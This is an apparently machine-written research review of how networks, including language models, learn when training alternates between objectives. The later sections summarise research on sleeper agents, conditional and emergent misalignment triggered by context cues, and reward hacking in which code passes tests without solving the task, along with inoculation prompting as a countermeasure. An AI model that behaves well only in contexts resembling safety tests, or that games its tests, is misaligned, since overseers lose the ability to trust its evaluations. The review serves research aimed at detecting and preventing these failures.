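A training step on article i moves P slightly down the gradient, then sets w equal to p_i, which brings the loss to zero. When article i + 1 comes up, w still equals p_i, so the step on P pulls the new article's point towards the previous one:

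p_{i+1} ← p_{i+1} − c(p_{i+1} − p_i)

Here c is the step size times the squared length of x_{i+1}. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so the step barely moves the other points. Over many passes with a small c, differences between neighbours shrink fastest and differences between opposite sides of the cycle shrink slowest. The points end up in a ring, in training order. The loss on article j is half the squared distance between p_j and the point currently in training, so it is greatest when training is on the far side of the ring from p_j and falls as training returns to article j.

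On a perfect circle, the loss would peak exactly halfway through the cycle, close to the observed peak at article 60 of 100. But recovery in the toy model keeps growing over many passes, whereas in the language models it reached full strength within two or three. The toy model also does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image models.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about alternating objectives. First, Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same articles, so the models were memorising. When the researchers randomly masked words or shifted the excerpt between passes, recovery weakened but did not disappear. Second, the articles didn't conflict. At the end of training, the gradients of different articles mostly had positive cosine similarity, so a step on one article tended to lower the loss on the others.

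A network can also anticipate a phase only if other phases regularly come before it. In one test, the experimenters kept only the first and last of 25 articles in place and shuffled the rest. Some recovery on the first article remained, presumably because the same article always preceded it. In a schedule that alternates between safety and capability, a safety phase always precedes each capability phase. Capability could then recover before its own phase only if training on safety data improved it directly, which is unlikely if the two objectives conflict.

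### Slower forgetting with practice

*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019) found that forgetting can also slow with practice, using a small image network trained from scratch. The network learned to answer ten yes/no questions about pictures of colored shapes, such as whether a picture contains a red object. Training began with one question, and each later episode added another. Half of an episode's examples came from the new question, and the other half were split equally among the earlier ones. An episode ended when accuracy on every question so far reached 95%.

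The training needed to bring an old question back to 95% fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. By the last few episodes, the first question had almost stopped suffering from the arrival of new ones. To isolate forgetting, Davidson and Mozer copied the weights at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new question alone. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so they modelled accuracy on an old question after t batches as

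0.5 + 0.5·α·exp(−βt)

where α is the initial strength of the memory and β is the rate of forgetting. The fitted β fell as the number of earlier training rounds rose.

In this design, each extra round of practice on a question came with a new question, so the gain could come partly from training on more questions. The second question badly disrupted the first, and no later question did comparable damage. Davidson and Mozer therefore warn against judging forgetting from two tasks. But the early episodes may be more relevant to a developer who alternates between only two objectives.

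Forgetting also slows within a single phase. *FOREVER* (2026) tracked the loss on old tasks while Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, trained on new ones. The loss rose about seven times as fast early in training as later. This suggests that doubling the length of a phase causes much less than twice as much forgetting, and that halving it reduces forgetting by less than half.

Training can return to an objective without reusing the same examples, and repeating examples can do harm of its own. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) taught a model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before. A model trained on repeated solutions then solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for a model that saw each solution once. This was one synthetic task, but it suggests using fresh examples in each phase when enough are available.

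### Atari games in rotation

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite effect of repetition. They trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the future score from each possible action, and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agents cycled repeatedly through five or ten Atari games. Each visit to a game usually lasted 20 million frames, but some runs used visits of 10 or 50 million.

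On later visits to a game, the agents learned it less well than an idealised agent that starts afresh at each change of game. The results are learning curves, so no single score sums up the decline, but changes in the weights give an idea of its size. On the tenth visit to a game, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. For an agent that trained on one game throughout, the corresponding figure was 75%, so the length of training alone explains only a small part of the drop.

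Abbas and colleagues trace the problem to inactive units. The networks used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit outputs zero for an example, it passes back no gradient, so that example doesn't change the unit's incoming weights. As the rotation went on, fewer than 1% of the units stayed active, and the gradients collapsed.

The remedy they tested, the concatenated ReLU (CReLU), gives every unit two outputs, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). One of them is active whenever z is nonzero, so gradients keep flowing. Agents with CReLU kept their ability to learn but still forgot each game while training on the others.

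Smaller changes of objective were sometimes harmless. When the agents switched between modes of a single game, they lost learning ability in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders.

### Plasticity and its measures

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning after it has already had a lot of training. Experimenters measure it by giving the network a fixed amount of training on something new and recording how well it does. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, and either can happen without the other.

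The most extensive demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks that each involve telling two classes apart. The tasks stay equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy means that the network is learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse, at every learning rate shown.

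In a second test, the network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time and kept training on all the earlier classes. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task, and found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity:

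- The number of dead units, which output zero for every example, rose to as much as 25% after 800 tasks.
- The average size of the weights kept growing, which can make the loss surface badly conditioned and gradient descent slow.
- The *effective rank* of the layers fell, meaning that the units became more redundant.

To compute the effective rank, collect a layer's outputs on many examples in a matrix and find its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. Divide each by their sum to get fractions p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

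exp(−Σ p_k·log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, because nearly everything the layer computes lies in one direction.

These three measures don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made it worse but barely changed any of the three. Adam caused a much greater loss of plasticity than plain gradient descent and left about 60% of units dead. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

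A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) helped in many cases. On ImageNet, a network with this penalty was still improving after 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues got the best results from *continual backpropagation*, which gives a few of the least useful units new random weights as training goes on. In the CIFAR-100 test, it reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

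### Languages in rotation

The closest test to an alternating schedule for language models is in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026). They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters from scratch on eight languages in a fixed cycle, with 5 billion tokens of fresh text in each phase and up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and then discarded it. They measured how quickly the copy learned by the area under its loss curve, where a smaller area means faster learning.

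In the larger models, repetition first helped and then harmed. The 314-million-parameter model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before the trend reversed. The 83-million model got worse only after the seventh cycle, and the two smallest got worse from the first cycle onwards. The decline began at about phase number

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

for a model with P parameters, not counting the embedding table. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 phases, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this fits a result by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models of about this size became harder to fine-tune when pretraining went beyond 2 trillion tokens.

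Springer's models did not alternate, which suggests that switching is not the root cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues confirmed this by training their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. These models also lost plasticity, but later. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its initial learning ability after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, about 50% more than the 320 billion it took when the languages alternated.

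The usual measures tracked the decline in plasticity poorly. Average weight size fell for twelve cycles in the 106-million model while plasticity worsened, and rose in the 53-million model while plasticity improved. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became nearly inactive, but the 12-million model, which deteriorated badly, showed no trend toward inactivity after its fifth cycle.

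Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, propose a different measure. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a readout matrix W to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. The learning signal at the output is g = e − π, where π is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 at the correct word and zeros elsewhere. What reaches the rest of the network is Wᵀg, with squared size

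gᵀWWᵀg

If long training makes W less responsive in the directions that a new task needs, the same output error sends a weaker signal to earlier layers. Ren and colleagues found that this quantity fell along with the ability to learn, and that restoring the readout recovered part of that ability. In a milder test, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only a little plasticity after 20 passes each on mathematics, programming and general questions.

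*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the strength of weight decay (shrinking the weights) during pretraining affects how well a model fine-tunes later. The models that fine-tuned better sometimes retained less of their earlier ability, so a setting that helps a model learn in each new phase may also make it forget more.

### Abrupt and gradual switches

Nearly all tests of plasticity switch between tasks in a single step. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked how much of the plasticity loss comes from such abrupt switches. In their main test, a small network memorised a new set of random labels for the same 5,120 images of handwritten digits in each task. With abrupt switches, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks.

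To make the change gradual, they moved the target labels in stages from the old ones to a uniform distribution, in which every digit is equally likely, and then to the new ones. With 50 stages per switch, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a slight decline after task 35. Using only two stages, one to the uniform distribution and one to the new labels, helped only in part. The benefit therefore depends on the size of the steps as well as on clearing the old answers before learning new ones.

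A second method works for any pair of tasks. It starts with examples from the old task only and raises the share from the new task in small steps until it reaches 100%. On a text-encoding task with a cut-down T5 model, abrupt switching reduced the score on unseen examples to 20% after 50 tasks, while gradual switching largely preserved it.

Liu and Mou support these results with a theorem. Suppose the network's parameters x are near the bottom of a bowl in the loss f, and the loss changes to f(Wx), where W is a matrix close to the identity. The bowl moves and stretches only a little, so the parameters are still inside it, and gradient descent takes them to its new bottom. Many such changes can add up to a large one. The theorem assumes that each new loss is a slightly distorted copy of the last, with an equally low minimum, but in a real network there may be no good solution nearby for the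 next stage.

Gradual change may protect a network only if it has spare capacity. In an earlier experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the "Slowly-Changing Regression" problem, only one bit of the input distribution flips at a time, yet networks lost plasticity whichever of six common types of unit they used. The learning network had five hidden units and was imitating one with a hundred, so it could never fit the whole problem and had to keep revising its approximation.

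A developer could apply gradual sampling to an alternating schedule by blending the data at each phase boundary. If the blend lasts the whole phase, this becomes mixed training in which each objective's share of the data rises and falls. Blending will probably delay the loss of plasticity rather than prevent it, since a network trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity eventually.

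### Why repetition helps in some experiments and harms in others

The total amount of training separates the good results from the bad ones much better than the number of phases does. The step counts below are calculated from the batch sizes and numbers of passes in each experiment.

| Experiment | Steps per phase | Phases | Total steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia on 100 news articles | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | Recovery before each article returns |
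| Random labels for digits | 2,400 | 50 | 120,000 | Accuracy down to guessing |
| Eight languages, 83M model | 9,537 | 56 | 530,000 | Learning ability starts to decline |
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | 3,000 | 2,000 | 6,000,000 | About as good as a linear classifier |

The strongest evidence that duration matters comes from runs that improved first and declined later. The larger language models got better at learning Vietnamese before they got worse, and the CIFAR-100 network beat retraining from scratch until it reached 40 classes. The gains from repetition and the loss of plasticity may therefore be early and late parts of the same process. Five passes through 100 articles are too few to show the loss of plasticity.

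Pretraining strengthened anticipatory recovery, but models without pretraining recovered too, and Davidson and Mozer's network also started from random weights. Pretraining therefore does not explain the difference between the two groups of results. Model size affected both groups, with larger models showing more recovery and losing plasticity later.

Networks trained on fixed correct answers also lost plasticity, but learning from rewards makes the problem worse. An agent produces its own training data, so the data change whenever its behavior does, even if the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use on language models. Although the friction and the task stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed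 in every episode.

The tasks also differed in how much the network had to overwrite. The news articles were compatible with one another, while each new set of random labels contradicted the last. When Liu and Mou scrambled the pixels of images but kept the correct labels, test accuracy fell by only about ten points over 100 tasks. An alternating schedule requires less of the network than an endless series of new tasks, because it returns to objectives the network has already learned. However, the Atari agents still did worse even though they also returned to familiar games.

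For a language model with a billion parameters, the predicted threshold is 1.8 trillion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning uses. At half a million tokens per step, as in the language experiment, a cycle of 550 steps uses 275 million tokens, so reaching the threshold would take about 6,500 cycles. But pretraining tokens also count towards the total, so a small model with a very long pretraining run could pass the threshold before alternation begins.

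A developer can't tell from the size of the weight changes alone whether a network is retaining more from cycle to cycle or losing plasticity. The changes shrank over training both in Yang and colleagues' language models, whose losses were falling on every article, and in the Atari agents, whose gradients had collapsed. The loss at the end of each phase distinguishes the two cases, provided that every visit to an objective gets the same number of steps. This loss stays level or falls from one cycle to the next if the network is retaining more, and rises if it is losing plasticity.

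## Conflicting tasks in blocks: one general solution, separate behaviours, or constant relearning

A network that keeps separate weights for each task can learn one task without overwriting another, and only needs a way to choose between the sets of weights. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent can build such a network when the tasks come in blocks (phases). Under other settings, the same network relearns each task whenever that task returns.

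Their tasks conflict completely. Each task has a fixed matrix that turns an input x into the correct output, and the two matrices give perpendicular outputs for the same x. Inputs look alike in both tasks, and nothing tells the network which task it is on. The network has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and two adjustable numbers called gates, c₁ and c₂:

output = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Gradient descent trains both the gates and the weights, but the gates have a time constant of 0.03 and the weights one of 1.3, so a gate changes about 43 times as fast as a weight for a gradient of the same size. Penalties discourage negative gates and keep the sum of the gates near 1. They don't force a choice between the matrices, because gates of ½ and ½ satisfy them as well as gates of 1 and 0.

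### How gates come to select a task's weights

Sandbrink and colleagues show that the problem reduces to two numbers per matrix, which measure how much it has learned of task 1 and of task 2. Call this pair w₁ for the first matrix and w₂ for the second. The target is (1, 0) during a block on task 1 and (0, 1) during a block on task 2. With e for the target minus the current output c₁w₁ + c₂w₂, each matrix and its gate follow

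1.3 · dw/dt = c·e

0.03 · dc/dt = w·e − (gradient of the penalties)

Suppose each matrix has learned one task, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with gates of 1 and 0. When task 2 begins, e is (−1, 1). Then w₁·e is −1 and w₂·e is +1, so the first gate closes and the second opens. The weights hardly change during the switch, because W₁ gets large updates only until its gate closes, and W₂ has little left to learn by the time its gate opens.

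If both matrices have learned task 1 and both gates are at ½, the gates get the same signal, so they can't separate. Separating them wouldn't help anyway. Neither matrix has learned task 2, so the network has to retrain both.

Sandbrink and colleagues call these two regimes flexible and forgetful. Training starts in the forgetful regime, but any small difference between the matrices makes the gates respond differently. The gates then send more of each task's updates to one matrix, which increases the difference. With fast, penalised gates, this feedback moved the network into the flexible regime within 20 blocks, and it adapted to each switch faster than to the last. A control with slow gates and no penalties kept relearning the tasks.

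An exact solution gives the cost of a switch in the flexible regime. Let G be the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 to −1 during a switch, and let S measure how specialised the matrices are, with 1 for complete specialisation. Then

S = √(1 − ½·(τ_c/τ_w)·(1 − G²))

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and weights. S is lowest halfway through, when G is 0. With the time constants above it drops only to 0.994, but with equal time constants it would drop to 0.71. The formula leaves out changes that affect both matrices alike.

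The gates react to errors, so the flexible network still needs feedback after every switch. If a developer froze it after a block on task 2, it would keep performing task 2 whatever the user wanted. It relearns very little at each switch, but it has not learned to recognise the tasks from their inputs.

An ordinary two-layer linear network with no built-in gates developed its own when the second layer had a faster learning rate and similar penalties. Sandbrink and colleagues also attached their gated network to a pretrained image network and alternated between two ways of labelling handwritten digits. For example, a picture of a 3 was labelled 3 in one task and 6 in the other. After the first few switches, the gated network quickly recovered its accuracy in each block, while the control had to relearn the labels.

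### Why longer blocks help

Sandbrink and colleagues varied the block length in the gated network while keeping total training time fixed, so longer blocks meant fewer switches. The matrices specialised more as blocks got longer, whereas longer phases in the two-quadratic model only made the parameter swing further. Specialisation also depended on fast gates and strong enough penalties.

One might expect each block to undo the previous one. To first order it does, because e points in opposite directions in the two tasks. But let s be the difference w₁ − w₂ early in training, when the gates are still nearly equal. The leading term that makes s grow is, up to constants,

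d²s/dt² = (s·e)e

Here e appears twice, so reversing its sign changes nothing, and the gains from successive blocks add up. A block of length B adds an amount proportional to B². A fixed training time T contains T/B blocks, so the total is proportional to T·B, and doubling the block length doubles the specialisation. With extremely short blocks the effect vanishes, which fits the earlier result that fast switching approximates mixed training. The derivation assumes blocks much shorter than the gates' time constant, so it explains the direction of the effect but doesn't determine how long a block needs to be.

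### Blocked and interleaved practice in people and networks

People can also benefit from long blocks. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked about 200 adults to decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. Leafiness determined which trees grew well in one garden and branchiness in the other, which participants had to learn by trial and error. Everyone had 200 practice trials per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2, and a fourth got the gardens in random order. The final test used new trees, gave no feedback and mixed the gardens at random.

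The group that practised in blocks of 200 trials did best, even though the random-order group had practised under conditions much closer to the test. It beat the random-order group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that switched every two trials by 0.80. It also did better on test trials where the garden had just changed, despite having switched gardens only once in practice. From the pattern of mistakes, Flesch and colleagues infer that long blocks helped people form a separate rule for each garden, while random order more often led to a single compromise rule for both.

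This advantage depends on the task. When the rules combined leafiness and branchiness in a way that is hard to put into words, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The long-block group still learned more accurate rules, but it made more random errors. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* cites earlier work in which blocking helped people learn categories with a simple rule and random order helped when there was no such rule.

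Flesch and colleagues then gave the same problem to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, with the garden visible in every picture. Under interleaved training, the networks quickly became almost perfect at both tasks. The same tree could require different answers in different gardens, so the networks must have used the garden to choose. Under blocked training, accuracy fell to chance after each switch, and the activity in the deeper layers changed to suit the latest task. The garden never changes within a block, so a network can reduce its loss without using it.

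Pretraining reduced the forgetting but did not remove it. A second network first learned to compress pictures of trees into two numbers, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness. Its encoder then supplied features for the main task. People who tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment likewise gained more from long blocks.

### When the tasks themselves keep changing

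A network may also learn one method that works for every task, including tasks it was not trained on. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) examines when transformers, the type of network behind language models, adopt such a method.

In their problem, a task is a vector t of eight numbers. The transformer sees a sequence of 16 inputs x with their outputs y = t·x + noise, and predicts each output from the pairs before it. It therefore has to work out t from the sequence while its weights stay fixed. Every training sequence uses one of M tasks, and M is called the task diversity. There are two good ways to estimate t:

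- The **memorising predictor** stores the M tasks and averages them, giving most weight to those that fit the sequence so far. With σ² for the variance of the noise, the weight of task t_m is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − t_m·x)²/2σ²), where the sum runs over the earlier pairs. No other method is more accurate on the M tasks, but this one does badly on new ones.
- The **general predictor** uses ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line that favors small coefficients. If X holds the earlier inputs and y the earlier outputs, its estimate is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. It works on any task from the Gaussian distribution that supplied the M tasks, but is less accurate on those M.

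Raventós and colleagues had already found that transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks move from the memorising to the general predictor as M increases. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues let the set change during training, in two ways. In the *random walk*, every task moves slightly at each step:

t ← (1 − γ/2)·t + √γ·(Gaussian noise)

An accept-or-reject test keeps the long-run distribution exactly Gaussian. Step sizes γ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and some runs had no movement. In *resampling*, new tasks replace old ones at random times, so each of the M places in the set holds 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks in succession. In both versions, M ranged from 2 to 4,096, and every run lasted 524,000 steps.

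Faster change made the transformers adopt the general predictor at lower task diversity. With 32 tasks, transformers trained on a fixed set or with γ = 0.0001 stayed close to the memorising predictor for the *current* tasks for most of training. At that step size, a task's correlation with its earlier self halves about every 14,000 steps, so the transformer had to replace its whole memory many times. At γ = 0.001, the correlation halves every 1,400 steps, and the transformer's predictions shifted towards the general predictor. Similarly, with 32 resampled tasks, the transformers memorised when a task lasted 52,000 steps on average, but not when it lasted 5,200. Each of these 32-task settings had only one run.

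Near the boundary, a network can switch between behaviours within one run, as a transformer did in a simplified problem with a single one-number task. It sometimes followed the moving task and sometimes settled on the long-run average. Training was unstable when there were few tasks and change was very fast. With two tasks and γ = 0.01, no run converged, and in such cases the error jumped between about 1 and 10. In the main random-walk test, transformers matched neither predictor when γ was 0.1 or more.

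The total number of tasks seen does not explain these results. Many transformers kept memorising even though they saw more tasks over the whole run than it takes to produce the general predictor when the tasks are fixed. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues offer two other explanations. The transformer may forget older tasks, so that only the number of recent ones matters. Or gradient descent may favour stable solutions, because every batch reinforces the general predictor while memorised tasks keep going out of date. Changing the tasks faster increases the number of recent tasks and also makes memorised tasks go out of date sooner, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

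To separate them, they suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would limit diversity while still making it a poor strategy to memorise only the current tasks. In the present experiments, tasks drift or disappear, and training never deliberately returns to old ones. A periodic schedule also allows a third solution, memorising the whole pool, which could be attractive when the pool is small. The results therefore can't show which solution a network would learn if training alternated between two fixed objectives.

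### A taxonomy of outcomes

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a general account of what training on changing objectives produces. It names two factors. One is how easily the model can tell the training distributions apart. The other is the pressure to share circuitry, which rises when skills transfer between objectives and when the objectives alternate quickly compared with the cost of building separate circuits. They give three outcomes:

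- If the objectives reward shared structure, the model becomes an *ecological generalist*, with one mechanism that works everywhere.
- If they reward different structures and are easy to tell apart, it learns a *conditional policy*, which consists of a specialist for each objective and a thin layer that routes between them.
- If they reward different structures and are hard to tell apart, the result is *strategy churn*, in which each phase partly overwrites the last.

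According to the post, real models probably contain a mixture of all three. The taxonomy is a best guess, and the post has no experiments or mathematics of its own to support it. Readers raised several doubts in the comments.

One commenter asked whether a conditional policy is a separate category, since a model that correctly chooses between behaviours is also a single structure that works everywhere. The respondent agreed that all three outcomes are generalist strategies in some sense and can contain one another, and suggested a test using a sleeper agent, a model that behaves badly only after a trigger. Researchers could ask the model, in a harmless context, whether it is a sleeper agent, and probe its internal activity for what it represents as true. If the model represents itself as a sleeper agent, calling it only a conditional policy would leave something out.

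The same commenter asked why a model would learn the router. Within each phase, the same specialist is always right, so choosing between the A and B specialists never lowers the loss. The model would need some overlap between the phases, or repeated switching. The person who replied agreed and said they had in mind a schedule that alternates between SFT and RL, which might be common at AI companies.

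The garden experiment supports this objection. The tasks conflicted and the cue was always visible, so the taxonomy predicts a conditional policy. The networks learned such a policy when the gardens were interleaved, but when they were trained in long blocks, they overwrote one task with the other.

Another commenter proposed switching speed as a third factor, and expected slower switching to cause more churn. The reply treated speed as part of the pressure to share circuitry. But in two of the experiments, slower switching had opposite effects: transformers kept readapting to the current tasks, while the gated network was better able to keep its tasks separate. This may be because the gated network had a fast, constrained part that could learn to select. If so, the effect of switching speed depends on the network as well as the objectives, which neither factor in the taxonomy covers.

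Each outcome has at least some evidence. The transformers that adopted the general predictor are a clear example of a general solution. The forgetful network of Sandbrink and colleagues is the best example of constant relearning, because its tasks conflicted and their inputs looked identical. A commenter who had worked on *Temporal Task Diversity* also put its memorising transformers in this category, though nothing in training rewarded retaining old tasks that never came back. The interleaved image networks learned a conditional policy, and some language models apparently do too. No experiment here varies both factors independently, and the same commenter called for a toy problem that would.

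### Good behavior that depends on the context

According to the post, the main risk of conditional policies is that they make safety tests unreliable. A model might behave well on anything that resembles its safety phase and badly elsewhere. This could happen without deception, because the model's good behaviour in the test would be genuine.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can produce such models. It builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Adding harmless data to the training seemed to prevent this, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it does.

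They first fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

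In another test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. They then asked the same questions but told the models to answer inside a Python template, which resembles the coding data. The rates rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in training.

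In the experiment closest to an alternating schedule, models trained first on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The conversations reduced misalignment even on prompts with coding cues. But after all 10,000, models that looked aligned on the standard questions could still be misaligned when the prompt contained those cues. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a model later trained with RL from human feedback.

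Mixed training had the same effect, so alternation is not the cause here. In each experiment, the good and bad examples differed in topic or format. The same is likely to hold for a schedule that alternates between conversations for safety and programming tasks for capability. Ordinary programming data are much less harmful than deliberately insecure code, so any split should be milder. Even so, a developer would learn more from safety tests in the format of every phase than from conversations alone.

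### Inoculation prompting

As a remedy, the LessWrong post suggests inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit instruction to the training data to produce the unwanted behavior. Suppose RL rewards a model for code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. This conflicts with the helpful behavior it learned earlier, so the post predicts that the model will develop a split personality. If the model is explicitly told to write code that only passes the tests, cheating counts as following instructions. The post argues that the model can then keep using its existing circuits and stay a generalist.

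In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method by using supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish answers highly probable, so the gradient changes the model's general behaviour less.

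A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. The content of the instruction mattered, since a similar prompt that did not mention flaws in the code did not reduce the misalignment.

In the tests by Dubiński and colleagues, however, inoculation left the models with conditional misalignment. The bad behavior returned when the models were given the inoculation prompt or harmless prompts of a similar form, sometimes even ones with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had also found that "You write insecure code" could make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. These results count as evidence against the post's claim that inoculation turns a conditional policy into a generalist, because here it gave the model a new condition for behaving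 badly. Conditional misalignment was lower, but not zero, when the model had generated the training answers itself or when those answers included reasoning. Both are usual in RL, so inoculation may work better there than these fine-tuning tests suggest.

Training with a fixed prompt can also make a behavior appear suppressed simply because the test omits the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that models learn to link what they are taught to any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a repeated system prompt. Removing the prompt then weakens wanted and unwanted behavior alike. They examined seven experimental designs and could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from this. They report that rewording the prompt from example to example sometimes restored the wanted behavior, but often made inoculation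 much less effective against unwanted behavior. In an alternating schedule, a fixed prompt on one phase's data could make the phases easier to tell apart and so encourage a conditional policy.

This can't be the whole explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the bad behavior worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time.

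Other work tries to find and remove the remaining triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the behavior back. A prompt is more likely to do so if it produces internal activity like that produced by the inoculation context, so developers might find dangerous prompts by comparing activations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attributes the remaining triggers to attaching the same prompt to every example, which gives the model no clear signal of when the unwanted behavior applies, and proposes a stratified version instead. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, add consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a cue is present. They found that this reduced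 the misalignment left after inoculation, with little downside.

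## Supervised fine-tuning alternated with preference learning or reinforcement learning

DPO or RL can undo part of the SFT that usually comes before it, so several groups have tried alternating between the stages throughout training. Fernando and colleagues study this for SFT and DPO, both theoretically and experimentally. They prove that switching only once can leave the model permanently short of the best compromise between the two objectives, and that choosing the objective at random at each step avoids this.

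### One switch between DPO and SFT

The proof uses a simplified language model. Each possible answer y to a prompt x has a fixed list of features φ(y, x), and training adjusts one parameter vector θ, much as if only the last layer of a network could change:

π(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(y, x)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(y′, x))

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. The SFT loss on one example is then

log Σ exp(θ·φ(y′, x)) − θ·φ(y, x)

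In the DPO loss, both answers belong to the same prompt, so the sums cancel and leave

−log σ( β(θ − θ₀)·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) )

where θ₀ is the reference model's parameter vector, and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers. Both losses are convex in θ, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If it misses a good compromise, the schedule is to blame.

Fernando and colleagues consider minimising the weighted loss λ·L_DPO + (1 − λ)·L_SFT by running T steps of DPO followed by T steps of SFT. They prove that for some datasets, the weighted loss stays a constant amount above its minimum for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, however large T becomes.

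The two-quadratic model shows where such a gap comes from. With optima at 0 and 1, curvatures of 1, and a weight of λ on the first loss, the lowest possible weighted loss is λ(1 − λ)/2. As the second phase gets longer, the parameter approaches the second optimum, where the weighted loss is λ/2, so the gap approaches λ²/2 rather than zero.

The theorem covers only one switch and does not address repeated cycles. In the quadratic model, repeating the cycle closes the gap only if the phases are short and the steps are small.

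### Choosing the objective step by step

The random method, ALRIGHT, picks DPO with probability λ at each step, so it amounts to SGD on the weighted sum, and the usual analysis for convex losses applies. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the expected gap after T steps is at most of order

log T / √T

Ignoring constants, that is 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.014 after a million. The step size is smaller for longer planned runs.

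This guarantee is for random switching. At equal weights, ALRIGHT switches objectives every two steps on average, and only one stretch in 512 on the same objective lasts ten steps or more. The theorem gives no bound for periodic schedules, including those with phases of hundreds of steps.

A second method, MAXRIGHT, trains whichever objective is further behind. It compares

λ·(L_DPO − L*_DPO) and (1 − λ)·(L_SFT − L*_SFT)

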